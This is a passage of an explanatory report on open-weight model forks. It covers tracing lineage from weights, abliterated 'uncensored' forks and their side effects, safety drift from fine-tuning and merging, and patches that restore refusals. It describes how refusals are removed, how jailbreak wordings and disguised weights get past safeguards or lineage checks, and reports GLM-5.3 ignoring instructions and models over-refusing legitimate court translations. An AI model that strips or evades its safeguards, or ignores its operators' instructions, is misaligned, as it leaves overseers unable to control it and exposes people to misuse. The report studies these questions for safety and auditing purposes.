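Even so, the tool classified Monarch's result as ambiguous because the mixture removed only 22% of the error. Two of Monarch's parents had changed in almost the same direction, and the merging method had randomly discarded some of their changes.

The user also has to supply the right candidates. When the researchers gave the tool a model's grandparents without its actual parent, it assigned 44% to one grandparent, a figure that reflected distant ancestry rather than how the model was made. This would be a serious problem for Evenfall, because both its parents descend from Tarn and modelDNA's initial scan flags merges only between different families. The scan might name Tarn, but it wouldn't suggest greyfox's fork unless someone had added it to the database.

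### Telling parent from child

High similarity can show that two models are related without showing which came first. If greyfox's fork closely matches plotmill's Evenfall, a user may still not know which was built from the other. Upload dates can help, but someone may publish an old model late or upload a copy of one that has disappeared.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent. Two children of the same parent have usually moved away from it in different directions. From either child, however, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction.

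They measure this by choosing one model, $a$, as a viewpoint and comparing the directions from it to two others, $b$ and $c$:

$$C(a;b,c)=\frac{(b-a)\cdot(c-a)}{\lVert b-a\rVert\,\lVert c-a\rVert}$$

In the three-weight example, the directions from the base to its two fine-tunes are (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the base and to the other fine-tune are (−0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), with a similarity of about 0.71. The model with the lower similarity is more likely to be the parent, so the method correctly picks the base.

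Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families and got the direction right 95.3% of the time using one additional model. Averaging over every available relative raised accuracy to 99.4%. Two earlier methods scored 76.9% and 74.4%.

They also worked out when the method should fail. If $u_c$ is the child's change from the parent, $u_w$ is the additional model's change and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between them, the child gets the higher score only when:

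$$\rho<\frac{\lVert u_c\rVert}{2\lVert u_w\rVert}$$

The method can go wrong if the additional model and the child changed in similar ways, or if the additional model changed much more than the child. All 73 errors among its 1,542 single-model decisions occurred in such cases. An abliterated fork may therefore be hard to place if the only available relative has had much heavier training.

Li and colleagues took their correct answers from model cards and hub listings, which could contain mistakes. Most of their examples were direct descendants of a foundation model, so the results are weaker evidence about long chains like the one behind Evenfall. The method usually placed a merge below the base its parents shared, but it couldn't identify those parents.

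Someone using a fork through a website doesn't have its weights. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to chosen answers. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and the model's descendants tend to inherit that increase. If one model gives higher probabilities than another on a single task and similar ones on every other task, the first probably came from the second after training on that task.

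The researchers tested this on 25 family trees of models that they had built. Their main method found the correct parent for 74.0% of models when it used the actual training examples, but only 55.8% when it used similar examples that the models hadn't trained on. The method also required knowing the original model and the full list of training tasks, and it excluded merges. A customer of Venice.ai or an abliterated model service is unlikely to have all that information, even if the service reveals the necessary probabilities.

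### What weights can't reveal

None of these weight comparisons can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because the new model doesn't inherit the other model's weights. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training existing models on R1's answers, so a weight comparison could identify those existing models but not R1.

A maker can also deliberately hide a model's origin. Reordering or rotating its internal units can leave its answers unchanged while disrupting three of modelDNA's four signals. The spectra should still match, and it would be suspicious if they matched when the other three signals didn't. But researchers have defeated similar methods once thought robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that modelDNA could withstand extensive retraining.

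People may make false claims in the opposite direction, to take credit for someone else's work. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who passes off a popular fork's grandparent as its direct parent. The paper's test checks whether the knowledge in the fork, together with the changes made during fine-tuning, accounts for the supposed parent's knowledge. It relies on a trusted authority with access to the models and supporting evidence, including the weights from which the parent's own training began. The test could work in a legal dispute, but an ordinary user choosing a download couldn't run it alone.

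Even when a fork's listed parent is correct, the fork may behave differently, since its maker could have removed refusals or added a backdoor without hiding the parent. A user who knows the parent can compare the two models' answers to look for differences.

### Checking origins across a whole hub

Hugging Face could compare weights when people upload models, so that users wouldn't have to. It held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. If each scan took two minutes, scanning them all would take about 97,000 hours of machine time, or four days on 1,000 machines. At 1.5 MB per repository, the stored samples and signals would take up about 4.4 TB. These figures are rough because many models aren't language models and sizes vary, but the cost of computing and storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

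The hub's database would have to include forks as well as foundation models, or it couldn't connect Evenfall to greyfox. The matching would also need a very low error rate, because comparing one million models with just 37 bases would involve 37 million pairs. One false match in 10,000 would produce 3,700 mistaken links, some of which could lead to unfair accusations.

Signed records could cover new models more reliably when their makers cooperate. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes that each stage of a model's development produce a signed statement referring to the previous stage. Plotmill's record could then point to greyfox's, and the redistributor's could point to plotmill's. Quantized copies would also need a record of the build environment so that outsiders could reproduce them. But signed records wouldn't help with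 old forks or with makers who deliberately omit a parent model, so a hub would still need to compare weights.

A large blind trial would show whether those comparisons were accurate enough. An independent team could collect forks whose makers would share private training logs and merge recipes, then withhold those records from the people running the tools. To be 95% confident that the false-match rate was below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. It should report results separately for abliterated forks, four-bit files, merges within one family and deliberately disguised models, because a tool could score well overall by recognising ordinary fine-tunes of famous models and still fail on a file like Evenfall's.

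## Does an uncensored fork differ from its base only in refusing less?

Uncensored forks refuse far fewer harmful requests than ordinary models, though most still refuse some. Weidmann says abliteration changes nothing else, but researchers who compared forks closely with their originals found other changes in several. These forks were more optimistic about share prices, less truthful on a standard test and, in one case, much worse at arithmetic. Other forks showed almost no change on the benchmarks the researchers used.

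### Do the refusals go?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports the broadest test of refusals. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models from Hugging Face and to 5 models that still had their developers' safety training. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. He wrote new prompts with the help of DeepSeek-R1 because fork makers might have trained on existing published ones. GPT-5 classified the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

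Sokhansanj compared the averages of two groups instead of pairing each fork with its parent, so the gap may partly reflect differences between base models. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model trained to imitate R1, complied with 39% of the prompts, while none of the other four complied with more than 18%. The 20 forks included an uncensored version of the DeepSeek model, which complied more often than its parent.

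Uncensoring also worked better on some subjects than others. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% on harmful instructions, such as requests for help with fraud, and rose least on prompts that invited biased or stereotyped answers. The most compliant fork answered nearly everything in full, but the average fork still failed to comply with one prompt in five. A novelist who downloads an uncensored model may therefore find that it still won't write some scenes.

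Sokhansanj's test is weak evidence for his conclusion that modified models keep their abilities. About 0.6% of the forks' responses were errors and another 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither. The forks could therefore still write coherent text, but the test didn't measure whether they could still do arithmetic or get facts right, because all 50 prompts were unsafe requests.

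### A task that no model refuses

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task unrelated to refusals. He asked models to play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall. For each decision, every model read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript. The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, and each model answered every question five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall.

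The four models were Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion, and huihui-ai's abliterated fork of each. Fafuła ran them at their published precision, with the same software, settings and prompt. The two original models never refused, so he argues that abliteration couldn't have revealed an opinion that refusals had hidden.

| Measure | Gemma fork compared with original | Qwen fork compared with original |
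|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | 12.2 points more | 7.4 points more |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.008 lower | 0.109 higher |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 2.73, down from 3.68 | 1.29, down from 3.46 |
| Length of self-criticism | 4.0 words longer | 7.4 words longer |
| Predictions for one week, not two or four | Almost unchanged | About 55%, down from about 95% |

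In 5,400 decisions, the Gemma fork predicted a rise about 660 more times than its original, a difference of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). The Qwen fork predicted a rise about 400 more times than its original, or about 7 points (95% interval 5.0 to 9.7).

In each family, the fork made more optimistic predictions than the original in 16 of the 18 weeks. The forks' predictions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The main index of large Polish companies rose 15.4% over the period, but this can't explain the difference, since each fork received the same information as its original.

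Average stated confidence rose in the Qwen fork and fell in the Gemma fork, although Gemma's change was tiny. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose more noticeably, from 16% to 30%. Fafuła argues that if abliteration simply made models less inhibited, both forks should have become more confident. Someone who had tested only the Qwen fork would have wrongly expected Gemma's confidence to rise too.

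None of the models predicted prices well. On large companies, the Gemma fork's bets gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original's results stayed close to zero in both. A user who tried the fork during a few rising weeks might have thought abliteration had made it a better investor.

Fafuła recorded three predictions before collecting the data and confirmed only the one about optimism. He had also expected the originals to state very low confidence more often than the forks, but almost none of the models' answers fell below his threshold for very low confidence. He chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the results and compiled the list of doubt words after the run, so the findings that rely on them are more tentative.

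The study also covers only one fork maker, one task and one language, Polish. Huihui-ai hasn't fully published its procedure, so it may have changed something besides refusals. Fafuła didn't test a fork with equally large but unrelated changes to its weights. Its answers might have shifted just as much, because the models' decisions were close to coin flips. The missing test matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether removing refusals causes optimism than to a user, because the fork behaves differently from the original whatever the cause.

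### Two errors that looked like findings

Fafuła's earlier pilot gave a misleading result. He compared an original and a fork quantized with different tools. The fork appeared to no longer express doubt, which he initially attributed to abliteration. In the later test with unquantized models, the Gemma fork's stated confidence was slightly lower than its original's.

The models also looked unstable in the pilot. When a model answered the same question five times, its answers disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the later test. Fafuła attributes much of the difference to the pilot's quantization and more complicated prompt.

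The second error came from the chat template in Huihui-ai's Gemma repository, which was older than Google's and garbled the instructions at the start of the prompt. Fafuła noticed because he checked how many tokens each model had received. He discarded all the Gemma fork's answers and collected them again using Google's template. The Qwen fork's template also differed from the original, but it produced identical text.

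Fafuła used Google's template, so his results isolate the effect of the changed weights. Someone who downloads the fork would normally get huihui-ai's template too, so their copy could differ from Google's model more than his results suggest. A maker who promises that only the refusals have changed should therefore check the template as well as the weights.

These errors also make users' reports harder to interpret. Someone who compares a four-bit fork from one redistributor with a four-bit original from another could easily blame abliteration for a difference caused by quantization.

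### Evidence from a criminal court

A Swiss study gives the best evidence that removing refusals can help with legitimate work. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Some criminal rulings describe sexual violence and child abuse in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings nobody asked for.

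*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.3 70B with a version abliterated using Heretic. The researchers chose 100 severe passages from public rulings and turned them into 5,200 translation and summary requests in four languages. They ran each request three times, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time, and used a panel of three AI models to judge refusals and warnings.

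| Measure | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of court requests | 6.8% | 0% |
| Unwanted warnings | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Summaries that softened or omitted explicit details | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| Success of harmful requests | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Truthfulness score | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| General knowledge score | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Instruction-following score | 92.0 | 92.5 |

The first three rows are improvements for the court. A clerk who gets a refusal can see that something went wrong, but a softened summary may look complete. However, the judges often disagreed about which summaries were softened, and the reported figures rely on only one of them. The two models also wrote summaries of different lengths, which makes omissions harder to compare. The researchers read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the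 abliterated model included.

The abliterated model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests unrelated to the court's work. The court only needed the model to stop refusing to work with the court's own documents, so the method removed many more refusals than necessary, although Weidmann's supporters could say this is just what removing refusals means.

The 7.1-point fall in truthfulness is harder to reconcile with the claim that only refusals change. The other ability scores barely moved, and the judges rated the fork's translations only 0.01 to 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. An IT specialist at the court who tried the model informally found it wordier, which fits the longer self-criticism in Fafuła's study.

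Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested a ready-made abliterated fork of the same Llama model. Harmful requests succeeded 82.5% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than with their own version. Two forks with the same parent and label can therefore respond very differently to harmful requests.

The court might not need an abliterated model. Adding one sentence that identified the model as an assistant at the court halved Llama's refusals in a smaller test. Alibaba's unmodified Qwen3 32B refused none of the court requests and added no warnings. The researchers still recommend abliteration for this kind of work, particularly where an institution can't switch models. They kept their modified model private.

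### What happens to a model's abilities

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried abliteration tools on 16 models. He measured the effect on abilities for three of them, applying three tools to each and comparing the nine modified versions with the originals. Scores for general knowledge and common sense changed by at most 1.6 points.

Scores on a test of school mathematics problems varied much more. Seven of the nine forks scored within about 1.5 points of their originals, less than the margin of error of roughly 2.5 points for each score. An eighth lost 4.5 points. The ninth, a fork of Yi-1.5-9B, fell from 70.9% to 52.1%, far too large a drop to be explained by chance. A different tool raised the same model's score slightly, to 72.4%. Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle refusals may overlap with those that handle mathematical reasoning,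 but his results don't establish this.

Each result comes from a single run, and all the models were small by today's standards. Even so, the Yi forks show that a maker can't assume abliteration is harmless just because it worked well on another model, or because another tool worked well on the same one. A user can't always tell from a fork's page which tool its maker used.

A novelist may never notice a drop in arithmetic. A small business that uses the same fork to check invoices could lose money.

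### When the original hardly refuses

Some base models have few refusals to remove. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the unmodified GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could have peaceful or harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An abliterated fork couldn't have refused fewer of these tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government testing centre CAISI, was less critical, calling the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

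Anthropic's September 2026 study of the successor model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al.), found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, though it can also help people defend their systems.

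Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An abliterated fork might well inherit this fault, and a user who had never tried the original could wrongly blame the fork's maker. Similarly, to tell how much Audnai changed in its GLM-5.3 fork, a reader needs to compare the refusal rate Audnai reported with the original's rate on the same requests.

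### Do ready-made forks add risk?

How much risk a ready-made fork adds depends on what its users would do without it. Someone who wants help with a crime could look for a prompt that gets past the base model's safeguards, choose another model that rarely refuses, or make their own fork. If any of these would work just as well, the ready-made fork adds little risk.

Skilled people have been able to remove a model's protections cheaply for some time. Sokhansanj cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Young argues that publishing his comparison gave determined adversaries no new abilities, because they already had the tools. The same reasoning suggests that a well-funded criminal group gains little from someone else's fork beyond saving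 some time.

The argument is much weaker for people with little skill or patience. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that practical difficulties had kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously, and that GLM-5.2 removed those difficulties. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Saxe is writing about open models in general, but ready-made forks remove similar difficulties for people who don't know how to make their own.

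A ready-made fork may also work better than one a beginner makes. In the Swiss study, the public fork complied with harmful requests much more often than the researchers' own version, although they had designed theirs for court work. A beginner could badly damage a model's reasoning, as happened with Yi, and not know how to check for it.

Refusals matter more in long tasks. For example, if the original model had an independent 10% chance of refusing each step of a 20-step job, it would get through the whole job without refusing only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A fork that never refused would save its user from having to work around each refusal. This would help a criminal automating an attack, but also a security team testing its own network.

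The danger also depends on what the original model can do, since a weak model is still weak without its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivals leading closed models at agentic work (tasks that take a model many steps) and costs about half as much to run. Evidence that uncensored forks did little harm in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what they can do now.

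There is still little public evidence of serious harm from the most capable open models. On 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Z.ai had also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

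People who favour open models weigh these risks against the benefits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The original weights already provide much of that benefit. An uncensored fork adds to it mainly if, as Hartford believes, refusals impose a few companies' values on everyone else.

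Ready-made forks probably add the most risk when the original model is capable and well protected and the person using the fork couldn't have made it. They add much less for a model like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards are easy to get past, so Z.ai's decision to release the weights matters more than anything a hobbyist does to them afterwards. No published study measures how many people are willing to misuse a fork but unable to get the same help another way.

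### What would settle the claim

A convincing test would compare many forks with their exact parents, rather than a few forks from one maker. Researchers could run 100 abliterated models from different makers, each beside its original at the same precision. They would need to run each comparison twice, once with the fork's template and once with the original's, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the template.

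They would also need control forks, edited by about the same amount but in ways unrelated to refusals. If these also became more optimistic or worse at arithmetic, almost any edit might have such effects. If only the abliterated forks did, removing refusals would be the likelier cause.

The tests should cover mathematics, truthfulness, harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and decisions like Fafuła's in fields other than finance. Before starting, the researchers should state how large a change would count as a failure. If they chose one percentage point, each test would need about 9,600 questions to measure a score that precisely with 95% confidence, assuming the model gets about half its answers right. A shorter test could reveal a collapse like Yi's, but it couldn't show that nothing had changed. Weidmann's claim would fairly describe abliteration if nearly all the forks stayed within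 the limit on every test.

Measuring added risk would take a different experiment, which researchers could run without dangerous material. They could train a model to refuse questions about an invented, harmless subject, then ask volunteers with varying skills to get answers from it within a day. Half would have only the original model and public tools, while the others could also download a ready-made fork. If beginners succeeded much more often with the fork and experts did equally well with or without it, the extra risk would come mainly from people who couldn't make a fork themselves.

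## Do safety-tuned, merged and quantized forks stay safe?

A fork's safeguards can be weaker than its base model's even if nobody set out to remove them. Training on harmless material, merging and some kinds of quantization can all weaken refusals, although each sometimes leaves them unchanged or strengthens them. The results vary so much between models that a reassuring name doesn't reliably predict how a particular fork will behave.

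### How harmless training weakens refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the new examples, not for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a few passes through harmless data erased a model's refusals. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have found the same kind of damage in several families of open models, including after LoRA training. A hospital that trains a model on medical questions could therefore end up with one that answers dangerous requests its base model refused.

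Peng and colleagues explain why protecting the weights in one part of a model isn't enough. A layer multiplies its input $h$ by its weights $W$, and fine-tuning can change both. If $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original values, the layer's result changes by:

$$(W_0+\Delta W)(h_0+\Delta h)-W_0h_0=W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0+\Delta W\,\Delta h$$

Suppose a weight goes from 2 to 2.1 and its input from 3 to 3.5. Their product rises from 6 to 7.35, and 1.0 of that 1.35 increase comes from the change in the input, which earlier layers produced. Peng and colleagues therefore restrict changes to the weights during training and penalise changes in the internal activity linked to refusal. They report that this produced less harmful output than rival methods did on four models, with little loss of accuracy on the new task.

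### An audit of public forks

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested forks that other people had published on Hugging Face. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 forks from four families of small, widely forked language models. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to check whether each card described the task, method, training data and safety measures. They then chose a varied set by hand from two families.

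The sample had 14 checkpoints, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. Two were the developers' finished models, used as the baseline. The sample favours well-documented forks, so its averages don't describe the whole hub.

Han and Takahashi scored each model from 0 to 100 on four axes, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. They kept about 40% of the prompts for the final scores. Five benchmarks measured compliance with harmful requests, five measured help with cyber misuse, three measured needless refusal and two measured general ability. Higher scores are better on every axis. The table gives each Llama model's difference from Meta's finished Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so a negative number means a worse result.

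| Model | Purpose | Harmful compliance | Cyber misuse | Needless refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretrained model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
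| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling software tools | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

The average loss of 4.9 points on harmful compliance, which Han and Takahashi call the safety axis, includes Meta's own pretrained model. That model isn't a fork and never had the finished model's safety training. Excluding it lowers the average loss to 3.1 points, and also excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO lowers it to about 1.3.

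On average, the four Qwen forks scored 0.7 points higher than the original for safety but 20.1 points lower for avoiding needless refusals. One fork, trained to call software tools, gained 18.5 points for safety but lost 29.7 for avoiding needless refusals. A school that chose it for its safety score might find that it refuses to answer pupils' ordinary questions. Another fork, trained for competitive programming, lost 13.5 points for safety.

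Small differences in this audit deserve little weight. Three AI judges labelled each answer, mostly choosing between two labels, and the majority decided. When Han and Takahashi checked agreement on answers from models they had repaired, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels at random. The researchers also gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, so the forks may behave differently with their own settings.

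### The fork trained on safety data

Aegis-SFT-DPO did far worse than the abliterated fork, even though its maker had trained it on NVIDIA's Aegis content-safety dataset. This doesn't necessarily show that a safety label is less informative than an uncensored one, because the audit's appendix suggests a different explanation.

In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the weights of Aegis-SFT-DPO and the pretrained model each differed from the finished Llama model's by 18.3%, while five of the other six forks differed by no more than 3.8%. The maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO therefore probably started from the pretrained model. If so, the fork never had Meta's full safeguards to lose. It scored 3.3 points higher for safety than the pretrained model.

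The other fork with an 18.3% difference, code-instruct, was trained on programming examples and scored 14.4 points higher than the pretrained model. A user who saw only "Llama-3.2-1B" in a fork's name could easily compare it with the wrong parent.

The abliterated fork's small drop in safety is also weak evidence that removing refusals has little effect. The finished Llama model scored only 55.8 for safety, so it already complied with many harmful requests. The system prompt also pushed the fork to refuse, and the fork's internal refusal direction was almost identical to the original's, so the edit may not have worked well. Sokhansanj's broader test is better evidence of how uncensoring usually affects safety.

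### Safety-tuned forks from organisations

Han and Takahashi also tested four forks of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. One of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard, scored 11.9 points higher than the original for safety and about 10 points higher for resisting cyber misuse. It also scored 9.2 points lower for needless refusal and 2.6 points lower for general ability.

These results support NVIDIA's safety aim, but Nemotron-Safety-Guard is a guardrail model, designed to check content for safety problems. A school would normally use it alongside a chatbot, so how accurately it flags harmful messages matters more than how well it converses. This audit didn't measure that accuracy.

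The same problem affects DynaGuard, a guardrail fork of Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 0.5 points higher than the original for safety but 23.0 points lower for needless refusal. When the researchers asked it for a message encouraging drug use among teenagers, it replied that the request was a clear violation, and the judges counted that reply as a successful attack.

The larger forks also included ordinary fine-tunes such as LeetCoder, which was trained on Python solutions. It scored 13.3 points lower for safety than the 8-billion-weight Llama model and 14.9 points lower for cyber misuse. Strangely, a fork trained to remove refusals scored 3.8 points higher for safety, which is another reason to be cautious about the scores.

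In the audit, four forks of Qwen3.5-27B lost an average of 2.3 points on safety. The abliterated fork lost 6.4, while ReAligned, which was trained to change political answers, gained 1.6. The audit didn't cover RealSafe-R1 or MAI-DS-R1, so it doesn't test their makers' safety claims.

### Adding refusals back

Han and Takahashi designed a patch that uses the idea behind abliteration in reverse. They ran the finished base model on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gave them a direction associated with unsafe requests. They scaled this direction to length one, called it $v$, and used it to calculate a small change to selected weights:

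$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v\,(v^{\mathsf T}W)$$

The patch strengthens the part of a layer's output that points along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the unpatched layer produces (3, 4), $v$ is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the patched layer produces (3.6, 4). Full abliteration would set $\lambda$ to −1, which removes that part and produces (0, 4).

The main version calculates a separate direction for each block of the model. For the small models, this took a minute or two on one GPU and required no training. The resulting adapter works on other forks of the same base, and a user can remove it. In principle, the laboratory behind Tarn could publish one patch for people to try on greyfox's fork, plotmill's merge or anyone else's.

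The patch raised the Llama group's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the finished model's 55.8. Resistance to cyber misuse rose by 2.9 points and general ability didn't change, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell by 2.1 points. Three of the eight models got slightly worse overall. Some of the side effects came from the choice of harmless prompts. When the researchers used ordinary instructions instead, two models that had refused more harmless requests after patching refused fewer.

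Safety scores rose by only 3.5 points for the small Qwen forks and 1.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama forks. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen forks gained 5.6 points on safety, but their scores fell by 7.6 points on needless refusal and 2.5 on general ability.

Even the gain of 8.5 points depends on how the judges' votes are combined. Using one judge alone would have given a gain of 12.1 points, while using either of the other two would have given a change of −0.1. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, although the two sets didn't overlap. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists deliberate attack. Anyone with the weights can remove it, and reversing its sign would weaken refusals.

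They compared it with two earlier methods on the same eight Llama models. SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal activity each time the model runs. RESTA adds to a model's weights a fraction of the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of a copy trained to behave unsafely. The table gives the change in each score.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Cyber misuse | Needless refusal | General ability | Average |
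|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi's patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |

RESTA looks at least as good for a general chatbot, because it improved safety and reduced needless refusals. SafetyLock improved safety about as much but made the models much less useful. Han and Takahashi tested each rival method at only one strength, so better settings might have changed the ranking.

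The choice of repair also depends on which data and models a person has. Seth and colleagues point out that protecting a model during fine-tuning requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished fork rarely has. Training the model to forget harmful material requires examples of that material. Patching the weights after fine-tuning usually requires the aligned base model, which is often public. A patch like RESTA or Han and Takahashi's is therefore the most practical option for most users.

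Seth and colleagues also complain that researchers usually test a repair method on their own damaged model, with their own judge. Their SafeTune library lets people run different methods under the same conditions. It reports needless refusals separately, so a model can't look safe just by refusing everything.

### Why results on merges conflict

Some researchers have found that merging makes models less safe, and others have found that it can make them safer. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one experiment. They made 120 merges from three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using four merging methods and five strengths. Each merge added either mathematical skill or an uncensored fork's changes to a base model. They tested every merge on the same 400 harmful requests.

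The unmerged Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of the requests. Adding mathematics lowered those rates to as low as 9% and 7%, while adding the uncensored fork's changes raised them to as high as 61% and 54%. The unmerged Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both kinds of merge raised its rate to between 51% and 65%.

The results depended on which changes were merged and how well protected the base model already was, while the merging method made little difference. The apparent benefit of adding mathematics came mostly from the judges misscoring requests for copyrighted text, so it isn't good evidence that a mathematics merge improves safety. Merging in a broad fine-tune on harmless instructions raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%.

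Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged post-trained models with their own pretrained versions to reduce the overconfidence that post-training had caused. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the best merges were less overconfident and gained more than four points of accuracy on a difficult knowledge test.

However, the merges produced more toxic text as the pretrained model's share increased. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same, and none was less safe than the pretrained model. A maker could honestly advertise such a merge as more accurate without knowing that merging had weakened its refusals.

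The choice of test prompts also explains some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues first used fixed requests, then an automated search that adapts each request to the model it is attacking. On a sample of 50 requests, one Qwen mathematics merge gave harmful answers to 10% of the fixed versions and 28% of the adapted ones, compared with 6% and 12% for the matching Llama merge. Publicly known jailbreak wordings, which don't adapt to the model, worked on 66% to 76% of requests to the Qwen mathematics merges and 22% to 24% of requests to the Llama ones.

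Merges of three more base models gave similarly mixed results. A mathematics merge of Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 2% of the fixed requests but 60% with the jailbreak wordings. The unmerged Gemma model had already failed 64% of the time with those wordings, so the merge had inherited the weakness. A maker who tested only the merge might wrongly blame the merging. The jailbreak wordings raised the rate from 14% to 70% for a merge of Qwen2.5-14B but left it at 14% for a merge of Phi-4-mini.

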